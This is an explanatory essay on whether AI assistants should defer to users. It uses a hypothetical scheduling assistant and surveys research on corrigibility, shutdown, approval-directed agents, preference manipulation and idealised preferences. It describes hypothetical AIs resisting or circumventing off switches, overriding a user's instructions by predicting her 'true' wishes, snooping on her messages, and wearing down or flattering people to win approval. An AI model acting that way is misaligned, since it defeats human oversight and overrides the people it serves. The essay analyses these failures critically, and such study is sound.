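They tested this in simulations with ten actions and a person who cared about ten features of them. When the robot's model left out features she cared about, it disobeyed too often, and she could end up worse off than if it had always obeyed her. Extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient than it should have been, but it still helped her. Suppose Ana's assistant has features for money, rest and friends, but none for loyalty to a colleague. If she takes three badly paid shifts to cover for someone who is ill, the assistant can only interpret them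 as mistakes and will "correct" them.

Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy for robots that choose whichever preferences best explain the orders they have seen, without assuming in advance that some preferences are more likely than others. Such a robot should follow a person's first order if any preferences in its model could justify it. The robot can therefore obey ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when the model was missing features and did little harm when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

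A system can also offer an alternative instead of simply obeying or refusing. One scenario in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that may refuse orders, has a supervisor tell a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and say that it is worried, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People then rate each response for things like appropriateness and trust. An assistant could similarly offer Ana three Sunday shifts in place of six weeknights. This often avoids the conflict, but if she declines, the assistant still has to decide whether to follow her instruction.

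### When the programmers have made a mistake

Milli and colleagues considered models with gaps, while Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered models with outright errors and found that uncertainty about preferences gives little protection against them.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, an error that makes the robot calculate +54 instead of −50. The robot then calculates that the risky action is good in every case, so it takes that action whatever anyone orders. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The most anyone can gain is 2, so people would be better off without the robot.

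Adding an off switch changes nothing. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is good or excellent, so it has no reason to obey an order to stop. The proofs about deference don't apply because they assume that the robot's beliefs are right, given its evidence.

Programmers can do better by hard-coding the robot to shut down on command. People then get 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But a robot that has information about the hard-coding may find a way around the switch. If programmers give it a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If they give it the same reward it would get by carrying on, any gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

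Carey also found a flaw in the test for missing features. Suppose Ana's assistant records provisional and binding acceptances in the same way, and Ana always accepts provisionally. The assistant predicts her choices perfectly during the trial period, so it passes the test. It then starts making binding acceptances.

Carey recommended a small, simple module that programmers could verify on its own and that would override the rest of the system, even if the rest was full of errors. The system would also need to have no incentive to remove the module. For Ana, this could be a button that makes the assistant follow her literal instructions, regardless of its model of her. An assistant that attributes all her complaints to pressure from her manager has a fault similar to a sign error, because nothing she says can count against its plan.

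### Fully updated deference

Even without such errors, the assistant becomes less uncertain as it learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, thinks this defeats the whole approach. It is concerned about *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the argument with an AI that considers three theories of what people ultimately want equally likely. When it starts acting on the first, its programmers head for the off switch. It concludes that the first theory is wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right, and no action would score well on both. The programmers presumably know which is right, so the AI may do best to shut down and let them pursue it, even if they would be worse at it than the AI.

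But the AI could do better by preventing the shutdown, studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then acting on that theory itself. An AI that expects to be able to do this later has a reason to resist being switched off now.

The same thing happens in Ana's case if an hour spent reading her messages would tell the assistant for certain whether to decline Thursday's shift. When the assistant starts with 0.6 confidence, reading before deciding is worth 2.4, the same as asking Ana if she never errs. If she errs one time in ten, asking is worth only 1.92, so the assistant should read her messages and decide without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in their game, and that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

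If the assistant learned what Ana wants, she might have little to complain about apart from the snooping. The danger is that it learns something slightly different. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It takes account of what people think only until it finds out that they like red. An assistant with a milder version of this fault might ask Ana which friends she most enjoys seeing, and then decline all her shifts so that she can see them. It would use her answers only to fill in the details of a goal she never agreed to.

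Making the AI believe that it can't learn the right theory by watching people doesn't fix the problem, as Arbital explains. The AI defers only because it thinks that what people do reflects the right theory, and if it thinks that, it can learn the theory by watching them.

Russell replied to the essay with three objections. He first disputed its claim that nobody knows how to build an AI that plays assistance games. That may be true of deep learning, he said, but future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly. Yudkowsky granted that programmers can train systems to pursue clear goals in well-defined settings such as board games, but denied that they know how to direct such a system at particular things in the outside world.

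Russell also thought the essay understated the advance. The essay had argued that programmers who can't write down human preferences would now have to write down correct rules for learning them, so the problem had only moved. Russell compared this to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number and writing down a method that provably finds it, which he considered obvious progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that if the rule is wrong, the AI will pursue whatever the rule leads it to and still won't let people stop it.

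Russell's remaining objection was that the AI would let people switch it off after all, for the reasons in the original paper. He stressed that it would start from a weak prior, which rules out very little, and learn gradually.

This does help for a while. A system that has ruled out little has a lot to learn from Ana, and it should keep consulting her as long as she is its best source. A broad starting point also makes the system less likely to leave out a feature like loyalty. But gradual learning can still reach the wrong conclusion if it starts from a bad normative assumption. Once the system is confident, rightly or wrongly, it is in the bottom row of the table.

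*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unneeded shutdown and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. Neither of these holds for Ana, who sometimes changes her mind for bad reasons and talks to her friends when the assistant isn't there. An assistant could still defer to her, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

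Perhaps a machine shouldn't always obey, just as good parents don't do everything a furious toddler demands. In that case, an occasional refusal is no great loss. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) moves in this direction by requiring a system to shut down on request only in specified circumstances, since other behaviour may be desirable elsewhere. It also drops an earlier requirement that systems never cause people to shut them down. If a system's own actions would lead to catastrophe, it should be able to encourage people to switch it off. Similarly, if Ana's assistant finds it has been misreading her for a month, it should tell her and suggest that she turn it off.

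Someone still has to specify the circumstances in which the assistant defers. If they include "when Ana objects to a decision about her own evenings", she has the last word on those decisions because a person gave it to her, regardless of how confident the assistant is. That seems right, because people mostly want an off switch for the times when the assistant is confidently wrong.

### Approval at each step

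Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed judging the system's individual actions instead of giving it an ultimate goal. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its operator would consider best "upon reflection". Such an agent works out how Ana would rate accepting the shift, asking about it, or declining it, and does whichever she would rate highest. It doesn't start from the outcome she wants and look for ways to bring it about.

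An assistant whose goal is a well-rested Ana has a reason to hide a shift from her if that gets her to bed, but an approval-directed assistant doesn't if she would be angry to learn that it hides shifts. The same goes for disabling a switch or reading her messages to avoid a question. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents the proposal as an alternative to machines that pursue their own objectives, whose goals might come to shape the future as much as ours do. Christiano expected it to keep most of the benefits of goal-directed machines while being easier to define and more robust to errors. An overseer who is only a little more capable than the agent can catch its mistakes as they happen, if the agent isn't withholding relevant information.

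But "would consider" allows the assistant to predict Ana's approval instead of asking for it. If it predicts that a reflective Ana would rate silently declining the shift at eight out of ten and asking her at seven, it silently declines. The prediction has the same gaps as any other inference about her. Her approval governs each step only if she actually gives it, or at least sees what the assistant did and can reverse it.

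Christiano also distinguished two kinds of AI that learn what people want. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the ambitious kind as learning a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes, which it could keep pursuing after her death. It might choose radically different subgoals from hers over months or years if it thought they would better achieve what she really wants. The narrow kind learns the smaller goals she is already pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment.

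Ana's assistant is doing ambitious value learning when it concludes that she really wants a life full of friends and declines her shifts to give her one. A narrow assistant would learn that she wants shifts accepted quickly, hates double bookings and prefers the late bus. It could still be very helpful while she kept choosing her own larger goals. Christiano thought researchers had been too quick to dismiss narrow value learning as irrelevant to controlling advanced AI. He expected that, if effective, it would make even superintelligent systems much easier to control.

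Narrow learning suits someone in Ana's position well, but a narrow assistant will efficiently help her towards a goal that she ought to reconsider. Narrow learning also has no sharp boundary, since her overtime is a means to a flat, and the flat may be a means to something else. The further up this chain the assistant goes, the more of her life it can rearrange in the name of helping.

### Systems that change what people approve of

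Assistance games and approval-direction both rely on the person's judgment, and both can fail if the system can change that judgment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than endlessly encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

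Most alignment methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead model preferences that change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The same person can then rate the same outcome differently at different times, and the system's designer has to choose which ratings count.

Suppose Ana's assistant declines one shift a week for ten weeks and keeps mentioning her friends. For the first three weeks, she rates each free evening at −1 compared with working. Then the remarks take effect, and she rates each later free evening at +2. Complying with her original instruction would score 0.

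- By her rating at the time of each evening, the ten weeks are worth 11.
- By her final rating, looking back, they are worth 20.
- By her rating at the start, they are worth −10.

Two of these standards reward the assistant for wearing her down. Carroll and colleagues compare the first to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, and the second to common ways of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it. Without safeguards, such training may reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, if these get better ratings. The comparisons are somewhat simplified, but the incentive is plausible.

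A system that looks less far ahead has less to gain from slow persuasion. If Ana's assistant counted only the first four weeks, nagging her would score −1, so it wouldn't nag her. Carroll and colleagues proved that under fairly weak conditions, a system that adds up ratings made at the time will have an incentive to influence the person once it looks far enough ahead. But looking less far ahead can encourage other kinds of influence. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, because it ignores the trust it loses later.

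This also limits what approval at each step can do, because the assistant can still phrase a question to get a yes. "You look exhausted, shall I free up Thursday?" and "Shall I turn down Thursday's pay?" describe the same action, and a system that picks whatever earns the most approval will learn which wording people agree to more often.

Counting only Ana's original rating would remove the reward for wearing her down, but it would also hold her to a view she might have good reason to give up. It doesn't even rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he has come to hate it.

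They compared eight standards in all, and each has a serious weakness.

| Standard | Ana's ratings that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Rewards changing her early on |
| Final | Hers at the end | Excuses any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Can lock in her old views |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them |
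| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her views develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Hers right now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick manipulation, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those she could come to have, which must agree that she is no worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

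Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing the story behind an example can change whether the influence seems acceptable, even if the mathematics stays the same. Suppose that instead of nagging Ana, the assistant suggests a ten-week trial of one free evening a week, and she agrees. She dislikes the first three evenings, then realises how much she had missed her friends, and why. The ratings are again −1 three times and +2 seven times, so every total is the same. Dewey would call this an appraisal and the earlier version a successful campaign, but a system that has only the ratings can't distinguish the two.

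Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count as they change. But an AI system could run a thousand small experiments on what makes Ana say yes, which a friend usually can't do. The unambiguous-improvement standard is the most careful of the eight, since it rules out anything she would object to under any view she might come to hold. If she might come to resent every shift the assistant turns down, or might instead come to resent every shift it accepts, the assistant may have to let her answer the overtime offers herself.

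## Can an idealised version of the person authorise the correction?

Ana might come to hold some views because she had misread her contract or not slept. An assistant could instead count only her *idealised preferences*, which are what she would want if she were better informed, more rational or more reflective. If a wiser Ana would approve of declining the shifts, perhaps the assistant may decline them, whatever the actual Ana says on Wednesday evening.

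People already reason this way about small things. Someone who stops a friend from putting salt in her coffee is acting on what the friend would want if she knew it was salt.

### Railton's adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version of the idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body, tastes and circumstances and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. On Railton's account, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he would find them distasteful.

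Lonnie-Plus has to say what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, which may differ from what he wants for himself. He already has all the information, so he doesn't need to look for more, but he may well want Lonnie to look for some. An Ana-Plus who knew how every dinner would go might not want to attend, but still want Ana to go.

Railton thinks the facts about Lonnie make the liquids good, not the opinion of his idealised self, Lonnie-Plus. Similarly, the laws of physics fix the chance that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate, whatever a perfectly informed observer believes. Lonnie-Plus is therefore more like a measuring instrument, and Railton concedes that this instrument may disturb what it measures. Giving someone that much information and brainpower could alter his psychology, so Railton urges caution about claims that ignore this.

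Lonnie is an easy case because he also wants to settle his stomach, and that want already favours the liquids. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) notes that some philosophers, including Lin, argue that an account of welfare needs no idealisation. Ana's wants don't settle her case as easily, because the shifts and the dinners both matter to her.

Railton was also defining what is good for a person, which leaves open who may bring it about. Ana-Plus might want Ana to prefer free evenings and still be furious with software that secretly arranged them for Ana. To get Ana-Plus's permission, the assistant would have to ask her about the override itself, because it can't infer her answer from her view about the evenings.

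### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky offers a much more ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that if programmers could get a superintelligent machine to pursue a complicated goal at all, it should start from what humanity would want under certain conditions.

Yudkowsky began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and he shortened this to "Fred wants box B". The shorthand is harmless when Fred is looking for a diamond, but applied to Ana's evenings it becomes the step that Berlin called impersonation.

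The machine would predict what people would want if they met four conditions:

- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** Given an extra week to think, someone might see a much simpler way to get what she wants. This condition also covers thinking more intelligently.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The machine would leave out the wish to kill.
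- **They had grown up farther together.** People influence each other, so the prediction shouldn't be of someone who made all her decisions alone.

The machine would act where these predictions converge and different people's wishes fit together. It would use only the parts of people's personalities that they would want it to use, and it could replace its own method if humanity would prefer another.

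Yudkowsky named three things that make a prediction less trustworthy. *Spread* means the person could end up wanting several different things. *Muddle* means her wants conflict, as Ana's would if she missed the dinners whenever she worked and missed the money whenever she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need long education and argument to accept one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

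He didn't want to settle disagreements by simple majority. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also thought the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our remote future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. Within two days he had second thoughts about building these rules into the starting design, because they could make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt.

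If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the machine was to leave the question open and call a programmer, or else shut down safely.

Yudkowsky expected a good outcome to involve a few background rules that people could learn, with no attempt to optimise every detail of their lives. A later page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, reserves the proposal for extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. The proposal was not meant for managing calendars, but his idea of distance is useful for Ana's case. If she would skip the double-booked shift as soon as someone pointed it out, the distance is short. If she would give up the flat only after years of becoming a different sort of person, the distance is at least medium, and the assistant has much less basis for correcting her.

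### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered having actual people check the result before the machine acted. The programmers could review the predicted outcome themselves, or appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to review it and answer only yes or no. Whoever did the check could stop the machine but not adjust its conclusions to suit themselves.

He wasn't sure such a check would be necessary, and he saw a serious objection to it. Someone from the America of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be horrified, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from the present could likewise be horrified by moral progress and veto it. But without a veto, the machine could work as designed and still harm people because the design was wrong, and the judge may be the last person able to notice.

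One correspondent worried that the system could coerce individuals whose wishes differed from the majority's. Yudkowsky admitted that it could, but replied that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be imposing their own morality on everyone, and that the most they could do was appoint a Last Judge with an off switch. The judge protects people like Ana only indirectly, by giving a single approval on everyone's behalf.

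Ana might also never find out why the machine decided as it did. Yudkowsky denied that its conclusions would have moral authority, and said he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match them. But he also guessed that people would be worse off if the machine argued with them or showed them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. Ana would be free to disagree but would lack the reasoning she needs to find a mistake, which would be a bad arrangement for a personal assistant.

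### Comparing every possible life

Both proposals assume that an idealised person could know enough about her possible lives to compare them. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this person's standpoint a "birds-eye point of view", which takes in all the points of view she would have while living those lives. Rosati doubts that it can do what its defenders need. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, goes further and calls the approach unworkable.

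It is hard even to describe how Ana could reach such a standpoint. Reading about a life isn't the same as knowing what it is like to live it, so she might have to live each one. If she lives them in sequence, the first affects how she experiences the second. After thirty years as a manager, she wouldn't come to the Thursday dinners as the woman who has eaten with these friends since she was nineteen. Someone could erase her memory before each new life and restore all the memories at the end. She would then remember loving work in one life and finding it pointless in another, but she would still need an outlook from which to weigh these memories, and more memories wouldn't give her one.

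Removing a person's limits may also remove part of what makes things matter to her. Ana cares about Thursday partly because she has few free evenings and her friends won't always live nearby. Someone who had lived a thousand lives might not understand this better than she does.

A defender can reply that nobody needs to have lived a thousand lives to decide about overtime. An Ana who knew what the shifts pay, how long the deposit will take and how two weeks off would feel might be informed enough. This is a good reply, and it explains why small idealisations seem reasonable, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that the idealised self has seen everything relevant. Partial information can also mislead, as it would if Ana learned that a friend had complained about her but not that the friend had apologised the next day. And an Ana who has tried two weeks off isn't very hypothetical,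 since the actual Ana could become her by the end of the month.

### Two routes to a wiser Ana

The order in which she learns things may also matter. Suppose she has two sets of facts to learn, one about her career and one about her friendships.

On the first route, she learns about her career. Her employer chooses supervisors from people who work a lot of overtime, and she turns out to be good at organising a shift. She becomes absorbed in the work and grows close to the people she works with. She learns only then that the Thursday group has been struggling without her. She is sorry, but by now the group seems like a habit she has outgrown, and she decides to see them at birthdays.

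On the second route, Ana learns about the friendships first. One friend has been ill for months and relies on the dinners, and Ana starts hosting them. When she later learns about the supervisor's job, she mainly notices that it would take up her Thursdays, and she decides to rent for a few more years.

Both Anas now have the same facts, and neither has made an error of logic. Each thinks the other went wrong, the first by letting ambition decide and the second by letting guilt decide. An assistant that consults "the informed Ana" has to choose between them, and could easily choose the one who agrees with it.

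Railton could answer that Ana-Plus has all her information at once, so there is no order to worry about. But she still has to weigh the two sets of facts, and the routes differed in how much weight they gave each set. Railton allows that several sets of wants may appeal equally to an idealised self, in which case more than one option is best for the person. He also recognises a deeper worry, that "fully informed" may be too indefinite to pick out a single self.

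The two Anas may still agree on a lot. Neither would take a shift during her sister's wedding, and both would want to know what overtime pays. The assistant can reasonably rely on such agreement when it can't reach her. But they disagree about Thursday evenings, and information alone doesn't show which of them Ana should listen to. Yudkowsky would treat this as spread, and he wanted his machine to keep options open in such cases until people had decided for themselves. The assistant could do this by leaving the shift available and letting Ana choose.

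### Choosing an adviser

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was once fairly sympathetic to the view that a person's values are whatever her idealised self would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021), he argues that this view can't provide the independent standard people hope for.

A person's beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, with no separate list of goals that could be kept the same while making her cleverer. Idealising her is meant to produce a coherent set of values from this mixture. So nobody can choose the right procedure by checking that it preserves her "true" values, because the procedure is supposed to determine what those are.

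Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to anyone smaller. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the giant tells him this would be a terrible mistake. The giant may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have become an alien who started out as Carlsmith.

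A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He would now call that brainwashing, though after reading the novel he would say it had opened his eyes. "Full information" seems to require him to read the novel.

One option is to choose the idealisation procedure based on the person's actual attitudes. Ana could say that she trusts the self who has slept and talked to her friends, and distrusts the one who has spent a month reading articles about productivity. But she may be undecided about this too, and if her present choice is final, she can't be wrong about it. Another option is to use the procedure her idealised self would choose. Carlsmith finds this circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. This test is also too easy to pass, since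 someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

Different ways of idealising a person might all reach much the same conclusions, and Carlsmith grants that they may at least show patterns of agreement. Where they disagree, he thinks actual people have to decide how much authority to give each imagined adviser. People can consult as many of these advisers as they like, and none has authority over them unless they grant it.

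This returns the decision to Ana, who can still choose a bad adviser, such as the version of herself who never hears from her friends. But she can notice the mistake later and choose another adviser, which is a reason not to let the assistant choose for her in settings she never sees.

### When Ana rejects the advice

Suppose the assistant ignores these difficulties and tells Ana that a better-informed version of her would decline Thursday's shift. She considers its reasons and rejects the advice. She might be rejecting it because she is less informed than that version of her, so a defender of idealisation can't take her refusal as proof that the advice was wrong.

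Yudkowsky argued that a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the other person would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons were that people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He added that powerful machines need different precautions, giving the example of a genie that grants Fred a lethal wish because Fred has ordered it to stop arguing. He didn't think that counted as helping Fred. Ana's assistant is in some ways closer to the friend, because it predicts her poorly and she risks only a tiring Thursday.

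Rosati questions the adviser's authority more directly. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with the kind of person she wants to be. If Ana is trying to become less anxious to please, she may not want advice from an Ana who is just as anxious to please but better informed. Beaulieu replies by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivations, so that they also inform the advice. Yudkowsky's condition about being "more the people we wished we were" has a similar effect. Both changes make the adviser more like someone Ana could respect, but neither gives the adviser a veto over her.

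Shemmer (2011) adds another constraint in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. He argues that a fully informed self can't reasonably want a person to have a desire that it would be irrational for her to have. She needs a rational way to acquire the desire, so the advice can draw only on information that her informed self could reliably convey to her. If Ana can follow Ana-Plus's reasons, the assistant can pass them on and let her judge them. If she can't, then on Shemmer's view Ana-Plus shouldn't recommend the change.

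### Why Dewey wouldn't stop at the informed self

Dewey came close to the idealising view. As Anderson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the good as the object of desires we approve of in calm, informed reflection. But he differed from most later defenders of informed desire in two ways.

Idealising theories tend to leave the person's character as it is and improve only what she knows and how well she thinks. Dewey thought character needed appraisal too, because good and bad people enjoy different things. If Ana enjoys overtime chiefly because it lets her feel superior to colleagues who go home, better information about pay won't solve the problem. She has to ask whether she approves of being someone who wants the shifts for that reason, and what an impartial observer would think. Yudkowsky's example of Fred's hatred shows that an idealising theory can accommodate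 some of this. But Yudkowsky's machine would predict how Fred's character will develop, and Dewey wanted people to develop their characters themselves.

Dewey also denied that anyone could have complete information, because circumstances change and people keep imagining new ways to live. So a reflective person's approval is only evidence about what is good, and later inquiry can overturn it. Anderson adds that fully informed people would have no wish to learn more, so they would lack the learning that Dewey counted as part of a good life.

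Railton has answered part of this, since his idealised self can want the actual person to keep learning. An Ana-Plus who agreed with Dewey might therefore advise the assistant to tell Ana about the supervisor's job and her friend's illness and then leave her alone. That advice wouldn't authorise the assistant to override what Ana says she wants. But it would still depend on a finished Ana-Plus, and Dewey thought Ana would always be at some stage of finding out.

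### Predicted and actual endorsement

*Reflective endorsement* is a person's actual approval of a want, or of a correction to it, after considering it. A prediction that she would approve is not endorsement, even if it is very likely to be right. For example, Ana has not endorsed a free Thursday until she has thought about it and agreed to it.

Actual endorsement is also flawed, because a system can obtain it by choosing its wording or wearing a person down. Idealised preferences were supposed to filter out that kind of influence. But when the system predicts what an idealised Ana would want, its own errors and interests affect the prediction, where she is less likely to notice them.

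Even an accurate predictor can often be wrong when it overrides someone. Suppose the assistant considers 100 corrections to Ana's goals, of which she would accept 20 on reflection and reject 80, because she mostly means what she says. Its predictions are right 90% of the time for both groups, so it correctly predicts her approval for 18 of the 20 and wrongly predicts it for 8 of the 80. If it acts on every predicted approval, she would have rejected 8 of its 26 overrides, or 31%. If it asks her first in those 26 cases, she can reject the 8 mistaken corrections. If it overrides her silently, it may get no feedback on those mistakes and will continue to estimate its accuracy at 90%.

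The assistant can test a prediction about what Ana will say after reading a short explanation by showing her the explanation. It can't test a prediction about what she would say if she were fully informed, because she never will be, and any disagreement from the actual Ana can be blamed on what she still doesn't know. Predictions about a slightly better-informed Ana are therefore safer to act on, and the assistant can keep a record of how often they come true.

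Several of Yudkowsky's precautions are much weaker when the machine has to apply them to itself. The machine estimates the spread, muddle and distance, so an overconfident one will rate all three as low and won't stop. The Last Judge is outside the machine but has to trust the machine's preview of the outcome. Yudkowsky recognised this general problem, and wanted programmers to trust no part of the system until they had seen that part work better than they did. He also wanted them to verify, before running the whole system, that it was better than they were at checking its own design.

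Other people can check more of this when the AI is a personal assistant. The assistant could record its prediction before asking Ana, so that it can't adjust the prediction to fit her answer. She or an outside auditor could then compare the two. After a few months, the record might show that the assistant is nearly always right about double bookings but wrong about dinners a third of the time. Ana could then let it avoid double bookings without asking her. Her refusal and the off switch would have to work without the assistant's agreement. Otherwise, it could treat a confident enough prediction of her approval as a reason to ignore both.

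## Can a system help people appraise their wants without doing it for them?

An assistant could help Ana reflect instead of predicting what a more reflective Ana would approve of. It could ask what she wants the money for, or what goes through her mind when she turns down a dinner, and then act on what she concludes. Researchers have tried this with two systems. One interviews many people about their values and combines the results into guidance for a chatbot. The other talks to one person at a time to learn what that person means by a word such as "respectful".

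### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a method they call *moral graph elicitation*. They tried it with about 500 Americans, a sample representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

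GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider when it answers. People often start with a slogan or a rule, such as "abortion is murder". To learn what lies behind it, Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to find out what the person pays attention to when making this kind of choice. GPT-4 could ask about similar choices, the good that a rule is meant to protect, a time when the person lived by the value, or someone they admire for living by it.

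Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate enough for a proper talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because being open matters only as a means to meeting there.

When the interviewer has enough material, it writes a *values card*, with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. One card from the parenting question, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide someone towards their passions. If an earlier participant's card seems to express the same value, the system shows that card instead and asks how well it fits. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

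Next, GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards in which one value might be a wiser version of the other, and wrote a short story about someone who moved from the old value to the new one. Each participant read three of these stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. To count as wiser, the new value has to clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation.

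In one story, someone who used to care about instilling discipline realises that the point was always a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a stronger route to it. Participants agreed that this person had become wiser. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving between those two would mean turning to a different concern instead of understanding the first one better.

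The *moral graph* combines these judgments. Each card is a point, and an arrow runs from one card to another if most of the people asked think the second is wiser in a particular context. The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It passes credit along the arrows. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgments, although nobody compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues liken this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following up the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

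They hoped that this would bring forward the values of people with relevant experience, and they found some evidence that it does. In 60 of the abortion interviews, the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These women most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order as more judgments came in but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. But only about 13 of the 60 expressed it, and the evidence covers just one value on one question.

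### What the participants agreed to

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The method also scored better than two comparison exercises on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's written statements.

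Summaries of the fairness result overstate what people judged. The paper's abstract says that 89% thought the final graph was fair, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% found both the process and the output fair. But people were asked about the position of one card, after seeing three of the 85 values.

It's still an impressive number for a topic like abortion. But a person would feel represented by a card whether it described a value she already held, one she worked out during the interview, or one the model suggested and she was glad to accept. Cards are also easy to like, because the format only allows things that people would be proud to care about.

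Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who opened with ideological statements didn't feel less well represented. This is good evidence that participants didn't feel the interviewer had converted them to another cause, but weaker evidence that it hadn't converted them, since someone who has been won over would also agree with the result.

Nobody found out how the values work in practice, either. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether users would prefer such a model. Dewey would have called the cards hypotheses, because a parent can sincerely endorse "Igniting Curiosity" and then give it up after two more weeks of missed homework.

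### Teaching a system what "respectful" means

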